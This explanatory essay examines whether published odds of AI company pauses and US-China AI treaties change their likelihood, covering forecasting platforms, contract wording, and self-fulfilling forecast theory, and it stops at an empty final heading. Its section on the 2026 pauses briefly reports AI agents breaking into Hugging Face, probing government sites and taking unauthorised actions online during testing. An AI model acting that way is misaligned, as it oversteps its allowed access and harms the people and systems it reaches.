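# Do published forecasts of AI pauses and treaties change the chance that they happen?

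## What does it mean for a forecast to change what it forecasts?

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of what people will do can affect the outcome, because those people may read it and change their plans. Social scientists have argued about this since the 1920s, mostly over economic forecasts, bank failures and elections. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, as forecasting websites and betting exchanges publish the chance that an AI company will halt work on its models, or that governments will sign a treaty to limit the technology. A *published probability* (people also say *odds*) is the chance that a forecaster, platform or market publishes for an event. Some people who follow AI policy suspect that these figures also affect whether the events happen.

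### Where the numbers come from

Some websites ask people for their forecasts directly. On Metaculus, the best-known of them, each user enters a probability for a question and may revise it until the question closes. The site publishes a "Community Prediction", which is the median (middle value) of users' forecasts, with recent ones counting for more, so one user who enters 99% barely shifts it. When a question opens, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while so that the earliest forecasts do not sway later ones. Users stake no money, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists leaderboards, medals and tournament prizes as the rewards.

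In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so observers can read the price as a probability. Kalshi and Polymarket are the two large ones that use real money. In the basic case described in Kalshi's *How are prices determined?*, one person pays 70 cents for a Yes contract, another pays 30 cents for the matching No, and whoever is right collects the dollar. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, so offers of 34 and 40 cents appear as 37%, even though nobody may be able to trade at that price. If the gap exceeds ten cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead. Manifold runs similar markets in mana, a play currency that users cannot convert into cash.

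Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, disputes the common argument for real-money exchanges that only the risk of loss makes traders careful. He cites an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago, though he has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years. Real money has certainly attracted trading, with daily volume on Polymarket's US exchange rising from $50 million to $200 million between May and June 2026, according to Prospect's *Polymarket is America, America is Polymarket* (2026).

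Suppose a Yes contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if states sign an AI treaty by a certain date, and a No contract costs 90 cents and pays $1 if they don't. Someone who puts the chance of a treaty at 20% values Yes at 20 cents (0.20 × $1) and buys it. Someone who puts it at 4% values No at 96 cents and buys that instead. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance, and if they balance with Yes at 10 cents, newspapers report a 10% chance.

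A contract's price only approximates a probability. Kalshi writes that a price of *p* cents implies "about" *p* per cent, and concedes that very large traders, or a big group of irrational ones, can move a price away from its fair value. Fees and the spread between buying and selling offers can also keep the Yes and No prices from adding up to one dollar, in which case the two sides imply slightly different probabilities. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the best evidence on the size of the error. It examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that prices were good guides overall, but that people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Even so, the error is small in percentage points. In the paper's example, a 5-cent contract that pays off 3% of the time is off by only two points but loses its buyers 40%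 before fees. Cheap contracts thus tend to overstate the chance of unlikely events, and the paper can reproduce this pattern by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overrate small probabilities.

Their data stop ten days before a market closes, and many of the contracts were about things like the next day's temperature. A treaty question may run for years, which adds a distortion. A trader who is certain that no treaty will come can buy No at 90 cents and collect a dollar five years later, a return of about 2% a year if the exchange pays no interest on the stake. That gives her little reason to trade, so the price of Yes can stay at 10 cents even when almost nobody thinks the chance of a treaty is as high as 10%.

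A price also doesn't have to match what traders believe on average. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a model that Bürgi and colleagues summarise. In a simple version, every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it on whichever side looks better. At 10 cents, a dollar buys ten Yes contracts but only about 1.1 No contracts. Each Yes contract must be matched with a No contract, so the market balances when one trader in ten buys Yes. Those traders must think the chance is above 10% and the others must think it is below, but we can't infer anything more from the price. If the Yes buyers think the chance is barely above 10% and everyone else thinks it is zero, the average belief is about 1%. If the Yes buyers are certain and everyone else thinks the chance is just under 10%, the average is about 19%. In general, the average can lie anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*²,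 where *p* is the price. Under other assumptions about traders, the price matches the average belief, so this range is an outer limit and not an estimate of the usual error.

### What the number refers to, and how to grade it

Every forecasting question comes with *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether it resolves as Yes or No. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If the facts remain unclear, the site resolves the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the rules don't cover them, it annuls the question. Neither outcome affects forecasters' scores. If a question asks whether a leading AI company will "pause" before 2028, and a company stops its largest training run for two weeks while continuing its smaller ones, whether that counts as a pause depends only on the criteria.

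Readers of AI forecasts often confuse three very different events. A company's pause is a halt by one developer to some of its own training or development, which its managers can order or end in an afternoon. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop under a common rule that they agreed on or a government imposed, and each has to trust that its rivals have stopped too. An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or monitors AI development. Diplomats have to negotiate it, and legislatures usually have to ratify it. It need not halt anything, and could provide only for inspections of large data centres.

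A coordinated pause cannot be more likely than a pause by at least one company, provided that both questions use the same dates and the same definition of a pause. Neither probability limits the probability of a treaty in this way, since states could sign one without a pause and companies could pause without one. A high figure for "an AI pause" may therefore come from a question that a single company could resolve within a week by pausing. Someone who mistakes that figure for the chance of an international agreement may act on the mistake.

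Once enough questions have resolved, anyone can check a forecaster's record. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which she gave 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other numbers. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten questions and exactly one resolves Yes, the nine No questions contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the Yes question contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 0.90, so her score is 0.09. If she had answered 50% every time, she would have scored 0.25.

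Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. That is respectable, but scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because easy questions produce lower (better) scores. Calibration is also little help in judging any single forecast. If a platform gives an AI treaty a 10% chance and there is no treaty, 10% may have been right, but so may 2% or 30%.

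The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Not every plausible rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a hypothetical rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who reports the true 17% can expect 0.72 points, while one who reports 5% can expect 0.80. Metaculus avoids this by using a logarithmic score, under which 17% does best. Honest reporting is guaranteed to give the best expected score only if the forecast does not affect the outcome, which is always true of a die.

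### When publishing the number matters

A *performative effect* is any change in the outcome caused by publishing a forecast of it. The adjective comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains the term with the example of someone who apologises by saying "I apologize". If a minister keeps an estimate private and nobody acts on it, the estimate has no performative effect, however accurate it is.

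The classic case is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a run on an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound and prosperous, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and one Wednesday an unusual number of factory workers queue to withdraw their money. Other depositors see the queues and join them, and by the following day the bank has failed. Merton noted that the rumour helped to decide the bank's fate, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

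Sensible people can have good reason to join such a queue. Suppose a hundred depositors each have $1,000 in a bank that keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent out the rest. The first twenty to arrive get their money. A depositor who expects fifty others to withdraw is better off hurrying, even if she knows that every loan will be repaid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) gives the same condition: the rumour must be that more people are about to withdraw than the bank can cope with.

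Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that start out false and lead to new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". In a wider sense that suits published probabilities, a *self-fulfilling forecast* is any forecast whose publication makes the forecast outcome more likely, whether or not it was accurate to begin with. A 5% forecast for an AI treaty is in effect a forecast that there will be no treaty, so it is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes a treaty less likely.

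Merton also gave the example of two governments that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" preparations with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Both of his examples show how a forecast could change what it forecasts, but neither is evidence about AI. Depositors act within hours to save their own money, while diplomats and company boards move slowly and weigh many things besides the odds.

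Traffic forecasts, by contrast, tend to be *self-defeating*, meaning that publishing them pushes the outcome away from what was forecast. If a radio station warns that a motorway will be jammed at five o'clock, and enough drivers leave early or take another road, the motorway stays clear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the opposite case, a route that fills up because a navigation service predicted little traffic on it. Merton called this kind of forecast the "suicidal prophecy" and mentioned it only in a footnote. A warning that cuts the chance of a jam from 90% to 60% is self-defeating even on the days when the jam happens. Oskar Morgenstern asked in 1928 whether a forecaster can allow for such reactions and publish a number that still turns out right, and Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon took up the problem in the 1950s.

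The investor George Soros popularised a related word, *reflexivity*, in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He used it for a loop in which traders' views depend on the state of a market and the state of the market depends on traders' views. For example, a rising share price lets a company borrow more cheaply, which improves the business and then seems to justify the price. By extension, a *reflexive question* is a forecasting question whose answer depends partly on the forecast itself. A prediction market on a treaty could in principle contain such a loop, if a falling price reduced official support for the talks and traders noticed and sold again.

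A forecast can come true without having affected the outcome. Suppose a market prices an AI treaty by 2030 at 5%, and 2030 ends without one. In one case, a foreign minister saw the figure, decided that the talks were a waste of effort and recalled her delegation, so the forecast helped to cause the outcome. In a second, the talks broke down over inspections, nobody there had heard of the market, and the traders had simply judged the odds well. In a third, the figure made thousands of readers gloomier about treaties, but the negotiations went exactly as they would have gone anyway. Only the first case involves a performative effect, yet the Brier score is 0.0025 in all three. Merton observed that a prophet whose words brought about an event will cite the event as proof that he was right all along.

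To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast. A survey can show that people grow more pessimistic after seeing low odds, but the researcher would need further evidence that they then acted differently and that this affected the outcome.

In AI governance, the worry is that published odds of a pause or treaty could make either less likely. Low odds may discourage the advocates and officials who could bring one about. High odds may let those people relax, or push companies to race ahead before any limits arrive, so that a pause or treaty becomes less likely than the forecast implied.

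## Which forecasts of AI pauses and treaties are public, and how have they fared?

### Treaties

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for professional forecasters and specialists in AI and policy, an early attempt to put numbers on AI policy. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, which more than 25,000 people signed within five weeks. The organisers described four possible states of the world in 2030 and asked the specialists which developments might lead to each. Teams of specialists and professional forecasters then forecast the effects of various policies. For instance, they put the chance that more than ten companies or governments would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards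 computer hardware.

The organisers wanted the results to help US policymakers choose, so they hoped that the forecasts would affect the outcome. They also warned readers not to rely on the forecasts too heavily. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered a typical question. The organisers rated the forecasts' resilience as "low to moderate", meaning that new information could easily shift them.

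One group also wrote a story about how a lasting pause might come about. In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, terrorists use a similar model in 2026 to blackmail politicians on a huge scale, and the scandal pushes governments towards a pause. The US then leads the way to a treaty that bans training runs of more than about 10²⁸ computing operations. China resists at first but joins because its access to AI chips depends on joining. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025. The group also assumed that China would be at least five years behind, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A country only a year behind probably has less reason to accept such a treaty.

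The most direct public forecast of a treaty is the Metaculus question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, which covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. In October 2024, the site's users gave a 1% chance of such a treaty by 2025, 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. The treaty could be bilateral or worldwide, and one that only provided for inspections would count.

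The four figures also imply that Metaculus users saw the late 2020s as the best chance for a treaty, with the chance falling in each later five-year period if none had arrived. If there was no treaty by 2025, the chance of one by 2030 was about one in five (19 points out of the remaining 99). If there was still none by 2030, the chance over the next five years was one in eight (10 out of 80), and if there was none by 2035, the chance by 2040 was one in ten (7 out of 70). Someone who saw only the 37% for 2040 might have concluded that there was plenty of time.

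No such treaty was concluded in 2025, so the 1% forecast scored almost perfectly. This is a weak test, because anyone who predicts that governments won't conclude a major treaty within about a year will nearly always score well. The other three forecasts remain open, but they are too old to quote as current odds. They predate the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which put American dominance in AI ahead of diplomacy.

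In a smaller Metaculus exercise, eleven people made *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Metaculus shows a 1% chance of a "US-China AI Treaty" if the US banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The site later ruled that the ban or forced sale had happened, so it scored the 1% forecast, which resolved No, and annulled the 5% one.

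The forecasters may have seen a TikTok ban only as a sign that relations were already bad, which would explain the gap between 1% and 5% even if a ban would not itself make a treaty less likely. With only eleven forecasters, the gap may also reflect the opinions of two or three of them.

Some published odds don't reflect anyone's opinion. In April 2026 an automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions created Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026). The market resolves Yes if the two governments issue a joint statement by the end of 2027 that commits them to a specific, shared way of testing AI models for danger. This is much less than a treaty, but vague promises to work towards safety don't count. The market displayed 25%, but nobody had traded in it, so the figure was presumably just the opening price, and reporting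 it as a forecast would have been misleading. The system's own written estimate was 7%.

### Pauses before 2026

In September 2023, Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause any of their models before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities" (*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*). Fifty-two people made forecasts, and in January 2025 Metaculus resolved the question No for all three companies.

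A second question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), opened in March 2024 with a deadline of the end of 2025. A pause for any safety reason counted, but the company had to stop "all training runs above a certain size". When 85 people had forecast, the median was 2.5%, with the middle half of forecasts between 1% and 5%. By late 2025, with little time left, the median had fallen to 0.1%.

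Manifold had a market on the same event, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*, under the same rules, which count a pause of any length. The market stood at 12% when 57 people had traded and at 4% when 59 had. A reader could therefore have seen 12%, 4%, 2.5% or 0.1% for the same event, depending on where and when she looked. The deadline passed without such an announcement.

Metaculus users thought a weaker form of joint action was more likely. They gave a 10% chance that at least three leading AI companies would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their models' capabilities. Such a statement can be more likely than a pause by one company, even though a coordinated pause can't be, because companies can sign a statement without stopping anything.

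All the questions with these low forecasts resolved No. We would expect this if the forecasts were accurate, but also if they had discouraged people who might otherwise have brought about a pause. However, a few dozen forecasters on a specialist website probably had little influence over the companies.

### Kalshi's pause contract

The real-money market is much broader. Kalshi opened it on 19 December 2024 under the title "Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons before 2027?" The full terms, which determine what the price measures, are in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*.

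The contract pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons after the contract was issued and before the deadline. Pausing all models above a certain size would count, but so would pausing a single small model or "any other AI research". The clause sets no minimum length for a pause, so, read literally, it would pay out if a company stopped one experiment for an afternoon because a researcher had a safety concern.

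Under the full terms, Kalshi accepts as evidence releases from the four companies and reporting from The New York Times. The shorter rules on its market page mention only the newspaper, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. Traders who read only the shorter rules could reasonably have thought that a pause announced on a company's blog wouldn't count until the Times covered it. Longterm Wiki says this effectively makes the contract a bet on whether the newspaper publishes a certain type of article.

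The price therefore combines at least two probabilities. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance that one of the companies will stop some training for safety reasons, and a 20% chance that, if one does, the Times will report it in terms that Kalshi accepts. She values the contract at 10 cents (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10). A newspaper reader who sees "10%" will probably conclude that a pause is unlikely, even though this trader puts the chance at 50%.

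One trader complained about the wording in January 2026, writing that "Companies routinely pause development and delay the release of models over safety concerns." The complaint had merit. But the market was still open on 26 February, fourteen months after it began, although under its terms it expires as soon as a qualifying event occurs. Kalshi evidently didn't treat routine delays as pauses, so the contract was narrower in practice than its text, and Kalshi decided how much narrower.

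The terms also give Kalshi a good deal of discretion. The contract should pay out within a day of expiring, and corrections that a source makes after expiry don't count. But Kalshi may first review the outcome "at its sole discretion", and if it cannot determine what happened, it may decide the payouts itself. Such discretion matters when wording is loose. *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl by dancing onstage. Polymarket decided that she had, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds.

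To prevent insider dealing, Kalshi bars trading by employees of the four companies and The New York Times, and by anyone who holds material non-public information. An OpenAI engineer who knew in early August 2026 that a pause was coming therefore could not lawfully have made the price more accurate by trading. The terms also set an accountability level of $25,000 per trader, above which the exchange can ask about a trader's position.

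That threshold is almost as large as the total trading in the market, which Kalshi's page put at $27,258 by late February 2026. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* (2026), on a site that republishes prices from Kalshi and Polymarket, gives a price of 10% on 3 June, with $4 traded in the previous 24 hours. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, from a provider of cryptocurrency wallets, shows 13% on 8 June. These figures are second-hand, and ClearMarket's total for trading to date, about $5,000, is lower than Kalshi's own figure from February, perhaps because the two count different things. This was a *thin market*, one with so little money in it that a small order can move the price a long way, so a single small order may explain the rise from 10% to 13%.

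### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its model training in 2026 after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test in July. On 18 August the company said it had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. By 25 September it had halted more work on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident of its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

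Anthropic announced its own partial pause at the end of August. It temporarily halted reinforcement learning after agents in testing environments took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had previously said that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

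The table compares how four sets of rules would have treated these events, ignoring that two of the deadlines had already passed. The last row is a further question on Manifold about announcements before 2027 that cite safety as the main reason and involve some concrete action, such as delaying a product's release.

| What had to happen | OpenAI's pause of August 2026 | Anthropic's delay of November 2026 |
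|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: one of four companies pauses training or development of any model for safety reasons | Yes, on a plain reading | Probably, if delaying a run counts as pausing it |
| Metaculus: one of three companies announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size | Doubtful, since it covered one kind of training | Doubtful, since it covered one model |
| jleibowich and will_aldred: a company pauses a model because it detects dangerous capabilities | Arguable, since the trigger was what the agents did | No, since Amodei said that no specific incident or concern lay behind it |
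| Manifold: a major technology company announces a halt or delay, mainly for safety | Probably | Probably |

The 2.5% on Metaculus and the 10% on Kalshi were thus answers to quite different questions, and someone wondering whether "AI companies will pause" could have drawn the wrong conclusion from either.

On a plain reading of the contract's terms, Kalshi should have closed it in August and paid the holders of Yes. OpenAI, one of the sources that the full terms accept, announced the pause itself, and the reason was safety. An argument for No would have to be that the company was responding to a security breach, that a two-week halt to part of its training was routine, or that the Times hadn't verified the pause. It is unclear whether or how Kalshi has settled the contract, so it is too early to record the market as right or wrong.

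If the question resolves Yes, the June price of 10% will score badly. One surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, though, and the Hugging Face break-in was still a month away in early June. A better criticism is that 10% was too low even then, because the wording was so broad that OpenAI could satisfy it by pausing some of its training for a fortnight.

Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the published odds, so the fact that they paused when the market's odds were 10% doesn't show that low odds do no harm. They might have paused on the same day, or they might have paused earlier or for longer if outside observers had considered a pause more likely and pressed harder for one. A pause on the same day seems much more plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to their own agents' behaviour, and it is hard to imagine a board consulting a market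 that traded $4 a day. But this is only a judgement about how companies make decisions.

The company pauses are also no evidence about treaties, since no government had to agree to them. In his November essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development in general was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he called for an industry slowdown and for laws that would block the training of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. A reader might reasonably raise her estimate of the chance of regulation after reading that essay, but a six-week delay at one company gives her little reason to think a treaty with China is more likely.

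### The 40% on Polymarket, and who reads the odds

On 10 October 2026 Polymarket posted on X that there was a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month." The investment site 24/7 Wall St. reported the figure the same day in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). It called the figure "far too high for investors with exposure to AI infrastructure to ignore", on the grounds that traders had real money at risk. It also warned that a pause of any length would hit suppliers of chips, hardware and power first, since Anthropic is one of the largest buyers of computing power.

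Neither the post nor the article gave the resolution criteria or the amount of money in the market, both of which affect how to read the 40%. Anthropic had already paused some of its training a few weeks earlier, so a market that counted partial pauses should have had a much higher price than one that required a complete halt. 24/7 Wall St. described the chance that Anthropic "halts AI model training", which suggests a complete halt, but Polymarket's own sentence fits either reading. Polymarket also normally shows the midpoint between buy and sell offers, so it's possible that nobody had traded at 40%.

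It is unclear how the market resolved. The Associated Press account of Anthropic's November announcement, carried by ABC News, describes a delay that began in November and mentions no pause in October. No is therefore the likelier outcome, but the resolution depends on the market's criteria. Even a confirmed No would be weak evidence about the quality of a single 40% forecast.

The article is still useful evidence about readers. It gave a single figure, without a volume or a definition, and told investors to act on it or at least watch it, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported on 28 October that prediction markets were influencing how small investors speculate on such share sales, and that one Polymarket contract on the date of Anthropic's had drawn $6 million in trading. That is more than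 200 times the total shown on Kalshi's page for its pause contract in February. So odds about an AI company can reach people with money to invest, but the markets that attract heavy trading are mostly about share sales. A reader who has learned to trust those markets may give the same trust to a pause market with a tiny fraction of the trading.

Some opponents of a slowdown also follow the odds. The newsletter Faster, Please! favours rapid AI progress, and its author had been deeply sceptical that governments would do much to delay it, let alone create a system of global governance. This was partly because efforts to regulate social media had failed, Washington was polarised and the US was competing with China. By July 2026 the author was reconsidering, in *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, whose subtitle suggested that prediction markets "could be hinting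 at just such a possibility".

This is about the closest the public record comes to a case of odds changing someone's expectations about AI policy, and it involves only one writer. The markets may have changed the writer's mind, or the writer may have changed it for other reasons and then looked for a number to cite. We also can't tell from the article whether any of its readers went on to lobby harder for or against regulation. Investors' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced its delay, when a reader told to fear a pause might have expected them to fall. But those were shares in Anthropic, not its suppliers, and the company published a long essay on AI policy the same day, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay alone.

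## Can a forecast be correct if publishing it changes the outcome?

### Morgenstern's objection and two replies

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, believed that economic forecasts could never stay correct once people reacted to them. Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (*Economic Forecasting*), attacked the young forecasting industry, which looked for regular patterns in past business activity. According to Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, he had two objections. The first was that an economy is too complex for such patterns, a problem that better data might one day solve. The second was that any widely accepted forecast "sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Better data can't solve this second problem, since people react more strongly to a forecast the more they trust it.

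Suppose a respected institute forecasts that wheat will sell for $8 next year. Farmers believe it and plant more, and the large harvest brings the price to only $5. If the institute expects this and forecasts $4 instead, farmers plant less and the price rises to $7. Morgenstern compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. In one story, Holmes gets off a train early because he expects Moriarty to race him to the end of the line. If Moriarty had foreseen that, he would have waited at the earlier station, and if Holmes had foreseen Moriarty waiting there, he would have stayed on the train. Morgenstern thought this chain of guesses had no end and that adding more people made it worse.

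The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Moriarty gains when Holmes guesses wrong, whereas farmers only want a good price for their wheat and don't care whether the institute is right. Some announcement between $4 and $8, say $6, may therefore lead farmers to plant just enough wheat to bring the price to $6.

Two 1954 papers argued that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without sudden jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions from public ones, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, and concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events was making a good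 private prediction.

### Why a continuous curve must cross the diagonal

Their argument applies to any probability. The *response curve* R is a function that gives the true probability of an event, R(*p*), after a platform publishes the probability *p*. If nobody reads the forecast or cares about it, R is a flat line. A *self-consistent forecast* is a published probability that equals the true probability once people have reacted to it, so R(*p*) = *p*.

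The response curve can be plotted in a square, with the published probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve runs from the left edge to the right edge. If it starts at the bottom left corner or ends at the top right corner, it touches the diagonal there. Otherwise it starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere if it has no jumps.

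Let g(*p*) = R(*p*) − *p*, the true probability minus the published one. A forecast is self-consistent when R(*p*) = *p*, which means g(*p*) = 0. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, g cannot be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1. If g is zero at either end, that end is a self-consistent forecast. Otherwise g starts positive and ends negative, and a continuous function that does this must equal zero somewhere in between (the intermediate value theorem).

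Critics have mostly objected to the proof's assumption that the response curve is continuous. In a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education, John Barrow wrote that the theorem behind Simon's proof "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A person either votes or stays at home, and a government either signs a treaty or doesn't, but the response curve describes a probability, which can still change smoothly. If a hundred officials would each give up on a treaty at a slightly different published figure, the curve has a hundred small steps. As long as no step is larger than one percentage point, some published figure will be within a point of the probability that results from publishing it.

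A correct forecast may not exist if the true chance drops suddenly as the published odds rise. Suppose a foreign minister sends extra diplomats whenever the published odds of a treaty are below 10%, which raises the true chance to 15%. At 10% or more, the minister calls them home, and the true chance falls to 5%. Any forecast below 10% is then too low, and any other forecast is too high. A platform that kept correcting itself would alternate between 15% and 5% forever, much as Morgenstern feared. A sudden rise doesn't cause this problem. If the minister instead gave up below 10% and tried harder above it, forecasts of 5% and 15% would both be correct.

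*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues more broadly that Simon's proof rests on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics. This criticism is fair, because the proof assumes a stable response curve, so that the same number would always produce the same reaction. It also assumes that everyone sees the same number, but readers of AI forecasts could have found several figures for the same pause.

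Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model economy with many markets and uncertain conditions, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually". One does exist when the forecast is a single probability and the curve relating the published forecast to the resulting probability has no big downward jumps.

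### Three invented treaties

The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be several. In the following made-up examples, *p* is the published probability of the treaty. Nobody has measured a response curve for a real AI treaty.

- On the *rising curve*, R(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.5*p*. Good odds encourage the treaty's supporters, so each extra point of published probability adds half a point to the true one.
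- On the *falling curve*, R(*p*) = 0.30 − 0.5*p*, or zero once that would be negative. Good odds persuade supporters that they can relax.
- On the *S-shaped curve*, R(*p*) = 0.02 + 0.9*p*²/(*p*² + 0.16). Supporters do little when the odds look hopeless, join in large numbers as the odds improve, and have mostly joined already when the odds are high.

| Published probability | True probability, rising curve | True probability, falling curve | True probability, S-shaped curve |
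|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 30% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 7% |
| 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 15% | 34% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | 57% |
| 70% | 40% | 0% | 70% |

For the rising curve, a self-consistent forecast must satisfy *p* = 0.05 + 0.5*p*, so 0.5*p* = 0.05 and the only solution is *p* = 10%. For the falling curve, it must satisfy *p* = 0.30 − 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.30 and the only solution is *p* = 20%.

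A platform could reach these figures without knowing the curve if it could publish a number, learn the resulting true probability, publish that instead, and repeat. On the rising curve, 30% leads to 20%, then 15%, then 12.5%, and each revision halves the remaining distance to 10%. On the falling curve, 30% leads to 15%, then 22.5%, then about 19%, alternating above and below 20% while getting closer to it. However, real forecasters don't observe the true probability after each revision, only whether the treaty was eventually signed.

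The S-shaped curve has three self-consistent forecasts, at about 2%, 20% and 70%. Anyone can check the middle one by hand: 0.2² is 0.04, 0.04 divided by 0.20 is 0.2, and 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.2 is 0.20. But 20% is unstable, because near it each extra published point adds about 1.4 points to the true probability, so any error grows. If a platform publishes 19%, the true probability is 18.6%, and if the platform keeps revising its forecast to match, the forecast falls to about 2.4% after twelve revisions. If it starts at 21%, the forecast reaches 64% after twelve revisions and is still climbing towards 70%. Near 2% and 70%, an extra published point adds less than half a point, so errors shrink.

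Suppose a forecaster in this third world knows everything about the governments, campaigners and voters, including exactly how each will react to any number she publishes. She still can't work out a single probability of a treaty, because the curve crosses the diagonal three times. A forecast of 2% would be correct if she published it, and so would a forecast of 70%, but a treaty is 35 times as likely if she publishes 70%. She can't choose between them by aiming for accuracy. A scoring rule would favour one of the three, but for reasons unrelated to whether a treaty is a good idea.

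Defenders of ordinary forecasting can reply that there can be several self-consistent forecasts only if publication has an extraordinarily strong effect. If each extra published point always adds less than one point to the true probability, g falls steadily as *p* rises, so it equals zero for at most one forecast. A market such as Kalshi's pause contract, in which $4 changed hands in a day, is very unlikely to have an effect close to one point per published point. If each published point added 0.02 points to the true probability, publishing 5% instead of 10% would lower the chance of a treaty by a tenth of a percentage point, and forecasters could ignore the effect. The worry about AI treaties therefore depends on how much publishing a forecast changes the true probability, which can't be settled by a theorem.

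Forecasters also need to know how much the public believes them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that each level of public trust has its own correct prediction. On the falling curve, suppose half of the treaty's supporters ignore the platform and still believe the chance is 40%. If the average belief is what matters, the true probability becomes 0.20 − 0.25*p*, and the self-consistent forecast drops from 20% to 16%. A platform that published 20% because it overestimated its own influence would be wrong, even if it knew everything else.

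### Where the slope comes from

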